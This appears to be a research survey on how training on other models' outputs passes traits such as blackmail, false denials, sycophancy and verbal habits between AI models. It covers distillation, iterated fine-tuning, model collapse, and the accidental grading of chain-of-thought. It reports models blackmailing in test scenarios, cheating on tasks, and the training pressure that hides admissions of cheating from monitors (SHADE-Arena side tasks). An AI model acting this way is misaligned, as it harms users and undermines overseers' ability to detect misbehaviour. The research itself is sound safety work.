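He then wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the original 20,000. One student, trained with Qwen's answers to the new prompts, denied 48% of the facts. Another, trained with honest answers from Gemma 3 27B, denied about 5%. The two students differed only in which model answered the new prompts, 3% of the total. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the untrained Llama, because a base model may deny few facts partly because it often fails to give a usable answer.

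The honest answers added something the training data had lacked, rather than replacing something bad in it. Conmy calls such repairs "whack-a-mole" because they correct one behaviour and leave its underlying cause in the data. A developer might fix the answers about China without learning what else the student model had picked up from the ordinary answers.

The two traits also passed on to very different degrees. The blackmail rate moved about a fifth of the way from the student's original level to the teacher's, while the rate of false denials moved about four-fifths of the way. This suggests that a single retention factor cannot describe everything a student inherits from a teacher. The comparison does not show that dishonesty is more heritable than blackmail, because the students and tests differed.

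### Negative emotion after filtering

Conmy's results for negative emotion partly disagree with those from Google DeepMind. He trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on answers from Gemma 3 27B, one of the most negative models on this test. The student expressed more negative emotion than a similar student trained on answers from Llama 3.1 70B, so here the choice of teacher did matter. His teachers and students differed from those in the Gemini experiment, and either difference might explain the disagreement.

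Before training, a rater removed the 1,011 of 20,000 answers that had a negative-emotion score of at least 1 out of 10. The student still scored 0.68 on average. Combining several rating passes removed 1,988 answers but lowered the student's average only to 0.63. Almost all the extra answers removed were borderline cases that no pass had scored above 2.

The inherited trait was mild. The student's average came mostly from scores of 1 and 2, and even its worst outbursts were much less intense than the teacher's. Conmy checked whether the student scored higher only because it wrote longer answers, which give a rater more chances to find something negative. The student's score per character was still higher than that of Llama's student.

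### Transfers that failed

Blackmail did not pass to two smaller students. Qwen3.5-9B-Base committed blackmail in at most 1% of runs after training on Gemma's answers, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in one run out of 30.

The Llama result is weak evidence about inheritance, because nearly half of the trained model's answers in the test broke down into gibberish. The Qwen result is harder to explain. Conmy considered whether Nemotron inherited the trait because it was already a trained assistant and could handle the scenario better. But both Nemotron and Qwen engaged with the scenario, and both used the email tool inconsistently. It is still unknown why Nemotron inherited the trait and Qwen did not.

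Date confusion was hard to find outside Google DeepMind's own test. Conmy collected 704 summaries of documents dated 2026 from Google models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and his rater found no doubt about the date in any of them. He could not tell whether the trait was absent or his test was too weak to detect it. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post found such doubt in two Gemma models, but not much more than in a Qwen model. The evidence that a teacher passed on date confusion therefore comes from one team's experiments.

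The rater made a mistake in one version of the Llama test, in which the model wrote emails on behalf of every character in the story. The rater reported blackmail when the model, writing as the executive, threatened his mistress. Such an error matters a great deal when a result depends on one or two cases in 30, but much less when the count is 116 in 450, as it was for Nemotron.

### Controlled tests of correction and deletion

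More formal experiments support the distinction between replacing answers and deleting them. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) used a dataset with 6,849 known harmful examples, all bad medical advice, and the same number of ordinary chats. Training on such advice can make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and after training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did so 28.5% of the time.

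Epifano chose a random quarter of the bad advice and either deleted it or replaced each piece with a correct answer to the same question. Deletion lowered the misalignment rate only to 26.8%, while correction lowered it to 19.5%. When Epifano did the same with half the bad advice, the rate was 26.3% after deletion and 14.1% after correction. Each rate is an average over three training runs.

Part of the benefit came from having more good data, regardless of which questions it answered. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added correct answers to new medical questions, the rate was 23.1%, about halfway between the rates for deletion alone and for correction. Rewording some of the bad advice without correcting it brought no clear benefit, so the content of the new answers seems to matter more than the fact that they are new.

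In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that seemed to most influence whether a model admits that a question has no reliable answer. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers changed the behaviour consistently, and by more than rewriting random examples did. However, the new answers directly demonstrated the tested behaviour, so some effect is unsurprising.

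Deletion can work when it removes nearly every source of a trait. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary chats, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. When they deleted 6,000 examples chosen by a language model, including 97% of the bad advice, the rate fell to zero. Deleting a random half of the data lowered it only to 13.9%. Epifano left at least half of the bad advice in place, which was enough to sustain most of the misalignment.

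Rosser and Lee had much less success with seven habits that Olmo 3 acquires in fine-tuning, such as presenting both sides of an issue or leaning liberal. They used several methods to rank the training examples by how much they seemed to contribute to each habit, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and trained the model again. For every habit except refusing harmful requests, this generally worked no better than deleting examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% ranked as most responsible did not make the model use such phrases less.

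### Competing explanations

Engels and Nanda began with seven possible explanations for why filtering failed. Their experiments provide the following evidence about these explanations, but only for blackmail and date confusion.

| Explanation | What it claims | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in pretraining | The trait appears whatever the fine-tuning data | Weakened: Olmo's answers did not produce it |
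| Gaps in the prompts | The prompts leave some situations uncovered, so the model falls back on pretraining | Weakened: with the same prompts, the trait depended on the answers |
| Bad prompts | Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them | Weakened for the same reason |
| Subliminal learning | The answers carry a signal that works between models with the same starting weights | Weakened: teacher and student started from different weights |
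| Persona from pretraining | Fine-tuning leads the model to identify as Gemini and adopt what it has read about Gemini | Simple versions weakened: the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The answers imply a character that would also have the trait | Open |
| Mild examples | Weak forms of the trait escape the filter and generalise to stronger ones | Open |

Hidden signals sometimes cross between model families, so the case against subliminal learning is weaker than it looks. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. There was one training run per setting. An effect as small as the one in Llama is unlikely to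 account for all the blackmail in Gemini and Nemotron, but ordinary text can carry more than numbers can. Aden-Ali and colleagues exploited weak correlations in preference data, and this also worked across families.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) favours subliminal learning as the explanation for how students inherited another trait. Its teacher became peppier as a conversation went on. Students trained only on single replies, which cannot show a gradual increase, could still describe this habit in detail. Removing every example that a filter had flagged did not significantly change how often students reported it. But the Gemini experiments show that a trait can survive deletion because the student generalises from the examples that remain. The filter's failure is therefore poor evidence for a hidden signal, although the students' ability to describe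 the gradual increase is harder to explain without one.

Conmy tested a simple version of the persona explanation, in which Qwen learned from the answers that it was Gemma and then imitated descriptions it had seen of Gemma's negative emotion. He removed every answer containing words such as "Google" or "Gemma" and trained Qwen again. It no longer identified as Gemma, but it expressed just as much negative emotion.

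A student could still adopt a general character without learning any name for it. Rosser and Lee found support for this when they trained Olmo's midtrained model on coding problems alone, and it too began to lean liberal and present both sides. They suggest that midtraining had already taught it to play an assistant with these habits, and that almost any assistant data brings that character out. This explanation fits habits that many assistants share, but it is less convincing for blackmail and date confusion, which depended on which assistant wrote the answers.

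It is also hard to tell whether a student model picks up a trait from mild examples of it or from a character that the teacher's answers imply. In either case, the trait should increase with the share of answers from the teacher, as date confusion did, and remain after obvious examples are deleted. A test would need examples that suggest the same character without containing even a faint version of the trait, and nobody has a reliable way to check that examples meet both conditions.

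*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's written outputs can inherit its broad properties, but often do not inherit its rare behaviours. The teachers in its experiments refused almost every request that contained a secret trigger, and students trained on their text inherited little of this behaviour. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities could inherit substantially more, so developers who distil that way, as DeepSeek does, should be more cautious about rare behaviours. *Imprinting* (2026) finds that a broad disposition, how far a teacher puts safety ahead of practicality, can pass between model families through answers selected only for being correct.

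### Finding the answers to replace

To use replacement, a developer has to know which prompts matter, and this may not be obvious. Conmy writes that he would not have guessed that role-play was the key to blackmail. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine learning researchers samples from 64 datasets and asked which behaviour each dataset would induce. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

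Ye and colleagues had searched for datasets with unexpected effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge. Still, the result suggests that developers should not rely on people reading the answers. Training small students on different data mixtures, as Engels and Nanda did, takes more computing but measures the effect directly.

Changing the answers does not always help either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold markers from all of their training data, and the student used bold in as many answers as before. They changed only this one visible feature of each answer, whereas Engels and Nanda replaced the whole answer with another model's. The bold habit may also have come from midtraining, which this change did not affect.

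A developer who discovers a trait in a finished model may not have to repeat the fine-tuning. Epifano gave the misaligned models 107 more training steps on correct answers to medical questions, and their misalignment rate fell from 28.5% to about 2.4%. The same number of steps on ordinary chats lowered it only to 14.9%. Correct answers worked about equally well whether they were to the questions that had received bad advice or to new ones, so the repair may not require finding the bad examples. None of these experiments tested whether such repairs remove a trait or only suppress it.

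A new teacher can also pass on traits of its own. Conmy reduced blackmail with answers from Qwen3.5 9B, the model that had passed on false denials about China. He reduced the false denials with answers from Gemma 3 27B, the model that had passed on negative emotion. He used only a few hundred answers from each and did not report whether the repaired students picked up their new teachers' traits.

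## Experiments on models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs

A student model that inherits a trait may then teach the next model, and so on in a chain. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) followed seven traits through such chains in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The traits were explicit in their training text, unlike in the number lists that Vo and colleagues used for their ten-generation owl lineages. In most runs the trait held steady or faded, but one common kind of training strengthened it.

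### Seven traits over many cycles

The traits were sycophancy (flattering the user and agreeing with everything), hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious belief in luck, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, misalignment in the form of risky financial advice, and a mystical, gushing tone that the team called bliss. The basic experiment was a loop:

1. Fine-tune the original model on a small set of examples that show the trait. The result is the seed model.
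2. Have the seed model answer everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those answers.
4. Have the new model answer questions too, and repeat from step 3.

Only text passes from one cycle to the next. In a second version, the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate AI-written web pages that end up in pretraining data.

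GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 test questions from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. If s_j is the trait score in cycle j, a run counts as amplification when

s_j − s_seed ≥ 15 for at least one cycle j ≥ 4.

This definition is lenient, because a run meets it with a single high score even if the trait later fades. Still, only 12 of the 270 document runs met it: five for bliss, five for Nvidia and two for misalignment.

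Results were similar in runs with chat answers. When each model trained on 250 or 1,000 of its predecessor's answers, bliss stayed roughly level. In longer runs with enough seed examples, it lasted for at least 20 cycles. The retention factor was therefore close to one, and such a trait may take a long time to disappear on its own.

### Why growth was hard to repeat

Small changes in the amount of data often determined whether a trait grew. The belief in luck grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle.

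The team also repeated some of the runs that had shown growth, changing only the random seeds. When they reused the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 attempts. When they retrained the seed model as well, it grew in one of 170. The second figure is less informative because a retrained seed model could easily end up without the trait, leaving nothing to grow. For hopelessness, a few more seed examples raised the score sharply, from just above 5 with 14 examples to above 40 with 16 and above 80 with 18.

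Chance in small samples probably explains some of this. If a model shows a trait in half its answers, the share in a sample of 30 answers will typically be off by about nine percentage points, and in a sample of 1,000 by less than two. The next model learns from the sample, so these errors accumulate from cycle to cycle. A trait should therefore drift up or down when samples are small and stay steady when they are large, as Roe and colleagues found. Chance is a weaker explanation for hopelessness, which grew again in 20 of 30 attempts with the same seed models, so something in those models seems to have made growth more likely.

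Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew. Those with a growing belief in luck wrote strings of lucky emojis, and hopeless ones kept repeating "I'm sorry". A developer would notice such a fault before releasing the model. Sycophancy was an exception, because the models still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

### Preference training with carried-over weights

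Traits grew much more reliably under DPO. In each cycle, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers from the original one, as if users always preferred the newer model. Each cycle also started from the previous cycle's weights instead of a fresh copy.

In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, bliss and the belief in luck rose under a wide range of settings, sometimes to extreme levels. Misanthropy rose moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Scores in early cycles were often close to the original model's, so a trait can start to build up before a test detects it.

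When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and its scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

The DPO formula helps explain the contrast. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training increases

β · { log [p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)] − log [p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻)] },

where p is the model's probability for an answer and p_ref is that of a fixed reference model. The reference limits how far training moves the model. Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each cycle as the reference, so with carried-over weights the limit applied to each cycle separately and not to the total change.

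If each cycle adds 5 points to a trait, eight cycles with carried-over weights raise it by 40 points. A model that restarts each cycle gains about 5 points each time, but the gains don't accumulate. In the equation x_next = r·x + d, where x is the trait's level, carrying the weights over keeps r close to one, and the preference data adds d in every cycle.

Traits grew reliably only when weights were carried over and the model was repeatedly trained to prefer newer answers over older ones. When the team trained the same Qwen model on its own documents with carried-over weights but no preference pairs, no trait clearly grew. In ordinary fine-tuning, hopelessness grew again in 16 of 30 attempts with carried-over weights and in 20 of 30 with restarts.

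Coherence also declined less when a trait grew under DPO. The rater's coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, although sentences became much shorter. A trait could therefore grow while the model still seemed usable.

These DPO results come from one small model and at most a few hundred preference pairs per cycle. The setup also assumes that people prefer the newer answer however extreme it becomes, but real users might start to reject it. Still, some traits please people consistently. Ren and colleagues (2024), cited by Roe and colleagues, studied a bias toward length in a similar DPO loop. This is close to the hypothetical case of a model that pads its answers.

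### Whether to restart or continue

Another experiment, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback, also supports restarting. In this method, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training then pushes the main model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. Too much of this training leads to overoptimisation, in which the main model exploits the reward model's errors and its scores rise while its answers get worse.

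Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this training on a 410-million-parameter model. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges. They compared three ways to start each round:

- **Restarting** from the checkpoint made after supervised fine-tuning was the most robust method.
- **Continuing** from the latest weights worked worst. These models overoptimised in the second round, and their average score from the stand-in judge did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.
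- **Blending** the latest weights with the previous starting weights gave steady improvement on average, but did not rescue the runs that had gone badly wrong.

The restarted models still improved from round to round, because each new reward model trained on the preference data from all earlier rounds. A developer can therefore discard a model's weights and keep much of what it learned in the form of data. However, Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how much a model can gain from continued training. The developer also has to repeat work, which for Olmo 3 would be at most the nine days of post-training.

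A developer who keeps updating one set of weights should therefore keep a checkpoint from before preference training and compare every new version with it. Comparing each version only with the one before can miss slow growth, since a rise of 5 points may look like noise even when such rises add up to 40. Roe and colleagues also suggest limiting the number of consecutive rounds and tracking traits that human graders tend to reward, such as exaggerated positivity and hedging. Harmless verbal habits may be worth tracking too, since the creature words in OpenAI's models also spread through a feedback loop.

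### Verbal habits that grow without preferences

One study did find growth without any preference training. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, trained small base models on 3,000 of their own texts at each of ten handovers, carrying the weights over each time. Liu gave the models no initial trait and counted features of their writing.

| Feature in GPT-2's writing | Change over ten handovers | Average retention factor |
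|---|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" | +126% | 1.09 |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% | 1.04 |
| Long dashes | +29% | 1.03 |
| Passive constructions | −56% | 0.92 |
| Question marks | −92% | 0.78 |

Liu argues that features that need little grammatical structure become more common, while those that need more disappear. The evidence is mixed. Across five models, the amount of structure a feature needs had a correlation of 0.54 with its rate of decline, and a comparison run on human text showed no such pattern. But in GPT-2 alone the correlation was not statistically significant, and exclamation marks, which need no grammatical structure, fell by 99%.

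The apparent conflict between Liu's results and those of Roe and colleagues may partly reflect how each study measured change. Liu counted words and could detect changes of a few percent per generation, whereas Roe and colleagues counted a rise on a rater's scale as amplification only if it was at least 15 points. Small verbal habits may therefore grow over repeated training even when personas and beliefs seem stable.

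### Model collapse

Research on repeated training began with the concern that models would lose variety and accuracy as AI-written text filled the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Models first lose rare material from the original data, and later their output bears little resemblance to that data.

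Sampling alone can make rare facts disappear. A fact with probability q of appearing in each example is missing from a dataset of M examples with probability (1 − q)^M. For instance, a fact that appears once in 1,000 examples on average has a 37% chance of being absent from a dataset of 1,000. If it is absent, a model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its data will never produce it, and neither will the model's successors.

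In this simplified setting, only one kind of output eventually remains, and each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. If 60% of the first model's answers are padded, there is a 60% chance that all answers will eventually be padded, even though nothing favours padding. An early accident can have a permanent effect because later models cannot recover a kind of output once it disappears. The number of generations this takes grows roughly in proportion to the dataset size, M, so the process is slow with large datasets.

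Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on the previous one's output. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the team kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

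In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained chains of small language models on children's stories, starting each model from random weights. The error on test stories kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

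They also analysed a simple linear model in which each generation fits a line to noisy data. The table gives the approximate error relative to the first model's.

| Training data for each new model | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Only the newest synthetic batch | 10 | 100 |
| Only synthetic data, but more each time | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The original data and every synthetic batch since | 1.5 | 1.6 |

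If each new batch of model outputs replaces the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the batches accumulate, the batch from generation i is only 1/i of the data, so its noise moves the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds about 1.64, so the total added error stays below about 1.64 times what the first generation adds. Using more synthetic data without keeping the original data slows the growth in error but does not stop it.

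Even when data accumulated, the error still rose slowly in a chain of models that generated faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. The "real" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a fixed source outside the loop protected the later models even though humans had not written it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if that data traces back only to stable sources.

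Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting all earlier data, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, because a model's error can stop falling without growing from one generation to the next. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that enough human data can prevent collapse but that small fixed shares may not, and leaves open how much is needed.

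Keeping old data preserves variety but does not solve the problem of inherited traits. If the training pool includes padded answers from Model A, they stay there and can influence later models. The developer keeps such faults unless someone records which model wrote which text.

### Repeated selection

Developers rarely train on a random sample of a model's outputs. They select the better ones, and users also influence the data by sharing some outputs and ignoring others. Even a mild preference in this selection can have a large effect.

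Suppose half of a model's answers are padded. The developer draws answers two at a time and keeps one from each pair to train the next model, choosing the padded answer 75% of the time when the two differ. If each new model reproduces the selected mixture exactly, the padded share rises from 50% to 63%, 74%, 84%, 91% and 95% over five rounds. When padding is rare, its retention factor is about 1.5.

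Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, analysed a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs first and the public selects from what the next model produces. They reach three conclusions about the long run:

- If the two want the same things, only the outputs that both rate highest survive.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives.
- If their favourites have nothing in common, the owner determines what remains possible and the public chooses within it.

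They also prove that, when the two sides' favourites differ, such a process cannot simultaneously preserve both favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach a result that doesn't depend on the starting point.

In their formulas, both sides' preferences determine which outputs survive selection, and the original mixture affects only the proportions among those outputs. An initial habit that the selectors rate even slightly lower disappears. The influence of the starting point is therefore usually the mild, first-degree path dependence that Liebowitz and Margolis described, although an option that was absent at the start can never appear.

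The claim that the owner has the final say is less secure. If both selections multiplied an output's odds in every round, their order would not matter, and the output with the highest combined rating would win. Falahati and colleagues tested the claim with GPT-2 models selected for the length of their answers. The answers settled at around four words, while the public preferred five or six. The paper gives the owner's preference as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the second would mean that the owner's preference prevailed.

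The analysis also assumes that preferences never change, that models learn perfectly and that synthetic data eventually far outweighs the original data. Loosening such assumptions can change the outcome. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), another theoretical study, argues that retraining on selected data can avoid collapse when preferences are pluralistic.

### Repeated filtering

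Selection can also improve a lineage. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes training a model, using it to remove harmful documents from its own training data, training a new model on what is left, and repeating the process. According to Young, Meta reportedly took a step in this direction by using Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3.

If each round of filtering removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. Later rounds may remove a smaller fraction, but if the first removes 80% and the second removes half of the rest, together they remove 90%. Repeated filtering could matter a great deal for inherited traits, because deleting examples tends to fail unless it removes nearly every source of the trait.

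The cleaner data might also produce a model that is better at recognising harmful text, which would make the next round more effective. This path dependence would benefit the developer, since each early improvement would make later ones easier. Young also acknowledges that a model which has seen little harmful text might become worse at recognising it.

The process must eventually stop, because it only removes documents and there are finitely many. Young calls the end point self-consistent, meaning that the model trained on the remaining data would keep all of it. But a model can also keep harmful documents that it fails to recognize as harmful. If the filter always misses the same fifth of the harmful documents, that fifth will remain after ten rounds, whatever the formula predicts. Flaws in the written rules that the filter applies would persist in the same way.

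Mistakes also accumulate when filtering is repeated. A filter that wrongly removes 2% of the remaining useful documents in each round will have removed about 18% of them after ten rounds. Archiving the deleted documents would let a developer restore them. Young's paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown whether filters improve over several rounds. Young suggests testing this with a medium-sized model over five to ten rounds.

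## Evidence from released models: verbal habits, training faults and a rollback

Most of the chains described so far came from laboratory experiments on small models, but OpenAI found one in its own products. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, its models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage something else.

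### A reward for playful answers

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI found the first link to a cause only after GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures had become much more common.

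ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" came with a system prompt that asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The prompt explains part of this, since a model told to be playful will make odd comparisons. To see whether training had added to the effect, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the reward, this would have happened in about half. OpenAI does not say how much higher the scores were, but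 even a small difference adds up over many training steps.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if they quadrupled from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might also have quadrupled from 0.01% to 0.04% of other answers. This would be expected if training multiplied the model's general tendency to use the word, whatever the prompt. All the personalities share the same weights, so a reward restricted to one can also change the others.

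OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the direct test. Its evidence is still fairly strong, because if goblins had just become popular on the internet, the word would have spread more evenly, and that popularity would not explain why one reward favoured it.

### How the habit outlived its cause

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
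2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in its rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the word even more readily.

The first three steps depend on the reward, but from the fourth step on the habit can persist without it, because the word is now in a dataset that developers can reuse for any model. In the equation x_next = r·x + d, the reward adds a dose d to each generation, and reusing the rollouts raises the retention factor r.

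GPT-5.5 was never offered with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched its fine-tuning data and found many examples that contained the two words. Further checks also turned up mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and frogs, although most of the mentions of frogs were justified.

By then OpenAI had fixed its training process by retiring the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction against them to the standing prompt. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a short command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want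 the goblins back.

GPT-5.4 used the words less after mid-March, but this was not because the habit had been removed from the model either. Retiring a personality that produced two-thirds of the mentions of goblins would cut the total by about two-thirds even if the weights did not change.

It is unclear how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from reused answers and how much from the reward itself, which may still have been in use when the model's training began. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train one model with the reward and clean fine-tuning data, and another with the old data and no reward. OpenAI also gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair. The teacher-swapping experiments give some reason to doubt that the repair will fully work, since deleting the obvious examples of a trait often failed to remove it. OpenAI has a better chance of removing the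 habit because it also removed the reward, and because a word is much easier to filter out than a disposition to blackmail.

Liebowitz and Margolis would probably call this a remediable loss, though a small one. OpenAI had counted mentions of goblins in November and could have looked for the cause before it began training GPT-5.5.

### Reasoning traces exposed to the reward

Anyone can count goblins. A fault in shared training code may affect several models without producing anything so visible.

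Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this chain of thought (CoT) for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. Suppose a model produces eight answers that all cheat on a task, and the reasoning for one of them admits it. A grader that sees only the answers gives each a score of 1, so none has an advantage, meaning a score above the average. A grader that also sees the reasoning might give the candid answer 0.9. The average is then 0.9875, so the candid answer has an advantage of −0.0875 and each of the others has +0.0125. Training then discourages the model from admitting that it cheated, without discouraging the cheating itself.

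Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a fault of this kind in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the reward code access to the model's reasoning. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

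Anthropic's later models had faults of this kind too. Readers discussing the error online said it had affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic put the figure at roughly 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. It then reported that accidental supervision of reasoning had affected "a small fraction of episodes" for Claude Mythos 5, which it also released in another form as Claude Fable 5. According to the broker Webull, Anthropic later estimated that fraction at 2.7% or more and introduced controls meant to bring it below 0.1%.

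| Model | Episodes in which the reward could depend on the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Affected, share not given |
| Mythos Preview | About 8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 7.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | About 0.1% |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | At least 2.7% |

Reused code alone can make such a fault recur, even if a new model uses no old weights or text. But a single error that Anthropic repaired once would not explain the fall to 0.1% and the later rise to 2.7%. Mythos 5 may have begun training before the repair, as GPT-5.5 did in the goblin case, or new training tasks may have introduced new errors.

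### Redwood Research's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic should have prevented the error. It listed two earlier incidents. In the first, graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. In the second, a separate technical error exposed reasoning to graders in a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood thought the second incident should have led Anthropic to change how it checks its training code.

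Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few person-hours, and that building a fairly reliable process for catching such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks. One simple check is to read 100 random inputs to the graders. If a share s of all inputs contain reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − (1 − s)^100. This is over 99.9% when s is 8% and about 94% when s is 2.7%, but only about 10% when s is 0.1%, as it was for Opus 4.8.

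Reading samples would therefore have caught the large error but would probably miss rare ones. To catch those, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the score changes.

Redwood Research also praises Anthropic for disclosing the incidents. It notes that Anthropic's safety case for its current models relies little on readable reasoning, so the company may be more careful with the parts it does rely on. Redwood worries more that similar carelessness would be dangerous with more capable models, especially once AI systems write most of the training code.

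### Whether the exposure changed Anthropic's models

Anthropic does not know how much the error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers some effect plausible. In the discussion of Redwood's post, one reader argued that there was probably none, because a program can check the results of office and computer tasks, so the reward should not depend on what the model was thinking. Another replied that a grader might well mark down a stated intention to cheat, even if its job was to judge the result. Anthropic says that preference models, which score answers by how good they seem, sometimes saw the reasoning, which supports the second reader for at least some of the episodes.

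The tests show no clear sign of damage. In one called SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. In attempts with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time and earlier models about 0%. But the earlier models included Opus 4.6, which had the same fault, so the fault alone doesn't explain the rise.

Another test measures how well a model can control its reasoning, for example by not mentioning a certain word while it works on a hard question. A model that can do this might be better at hiding its intentions. Anthropic found that this ability peaked with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, then declined over the next two releases, and Opus 4.8 had one of the lowest scores. The scores didn't follow how much of each model's training the error had affected. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview even though the error had affected about as much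 of its training.

However, these tests mostly measure ability. Redwood suspects that training against reasoning mainly makes a model less inclined to mention things, without making it better at hiding them. A model could fail every test of deliberate concealment and still have lost the habit of writing "I could cheat here".

### OpenAI's investigation

OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of fault, ran it on past training, and found that graders had seen the reasoning of several models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not of GPT-5.5. It then looked for harm and concluded that there was probably no substantial effect. Redwood Research examined the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and mostly agreed.

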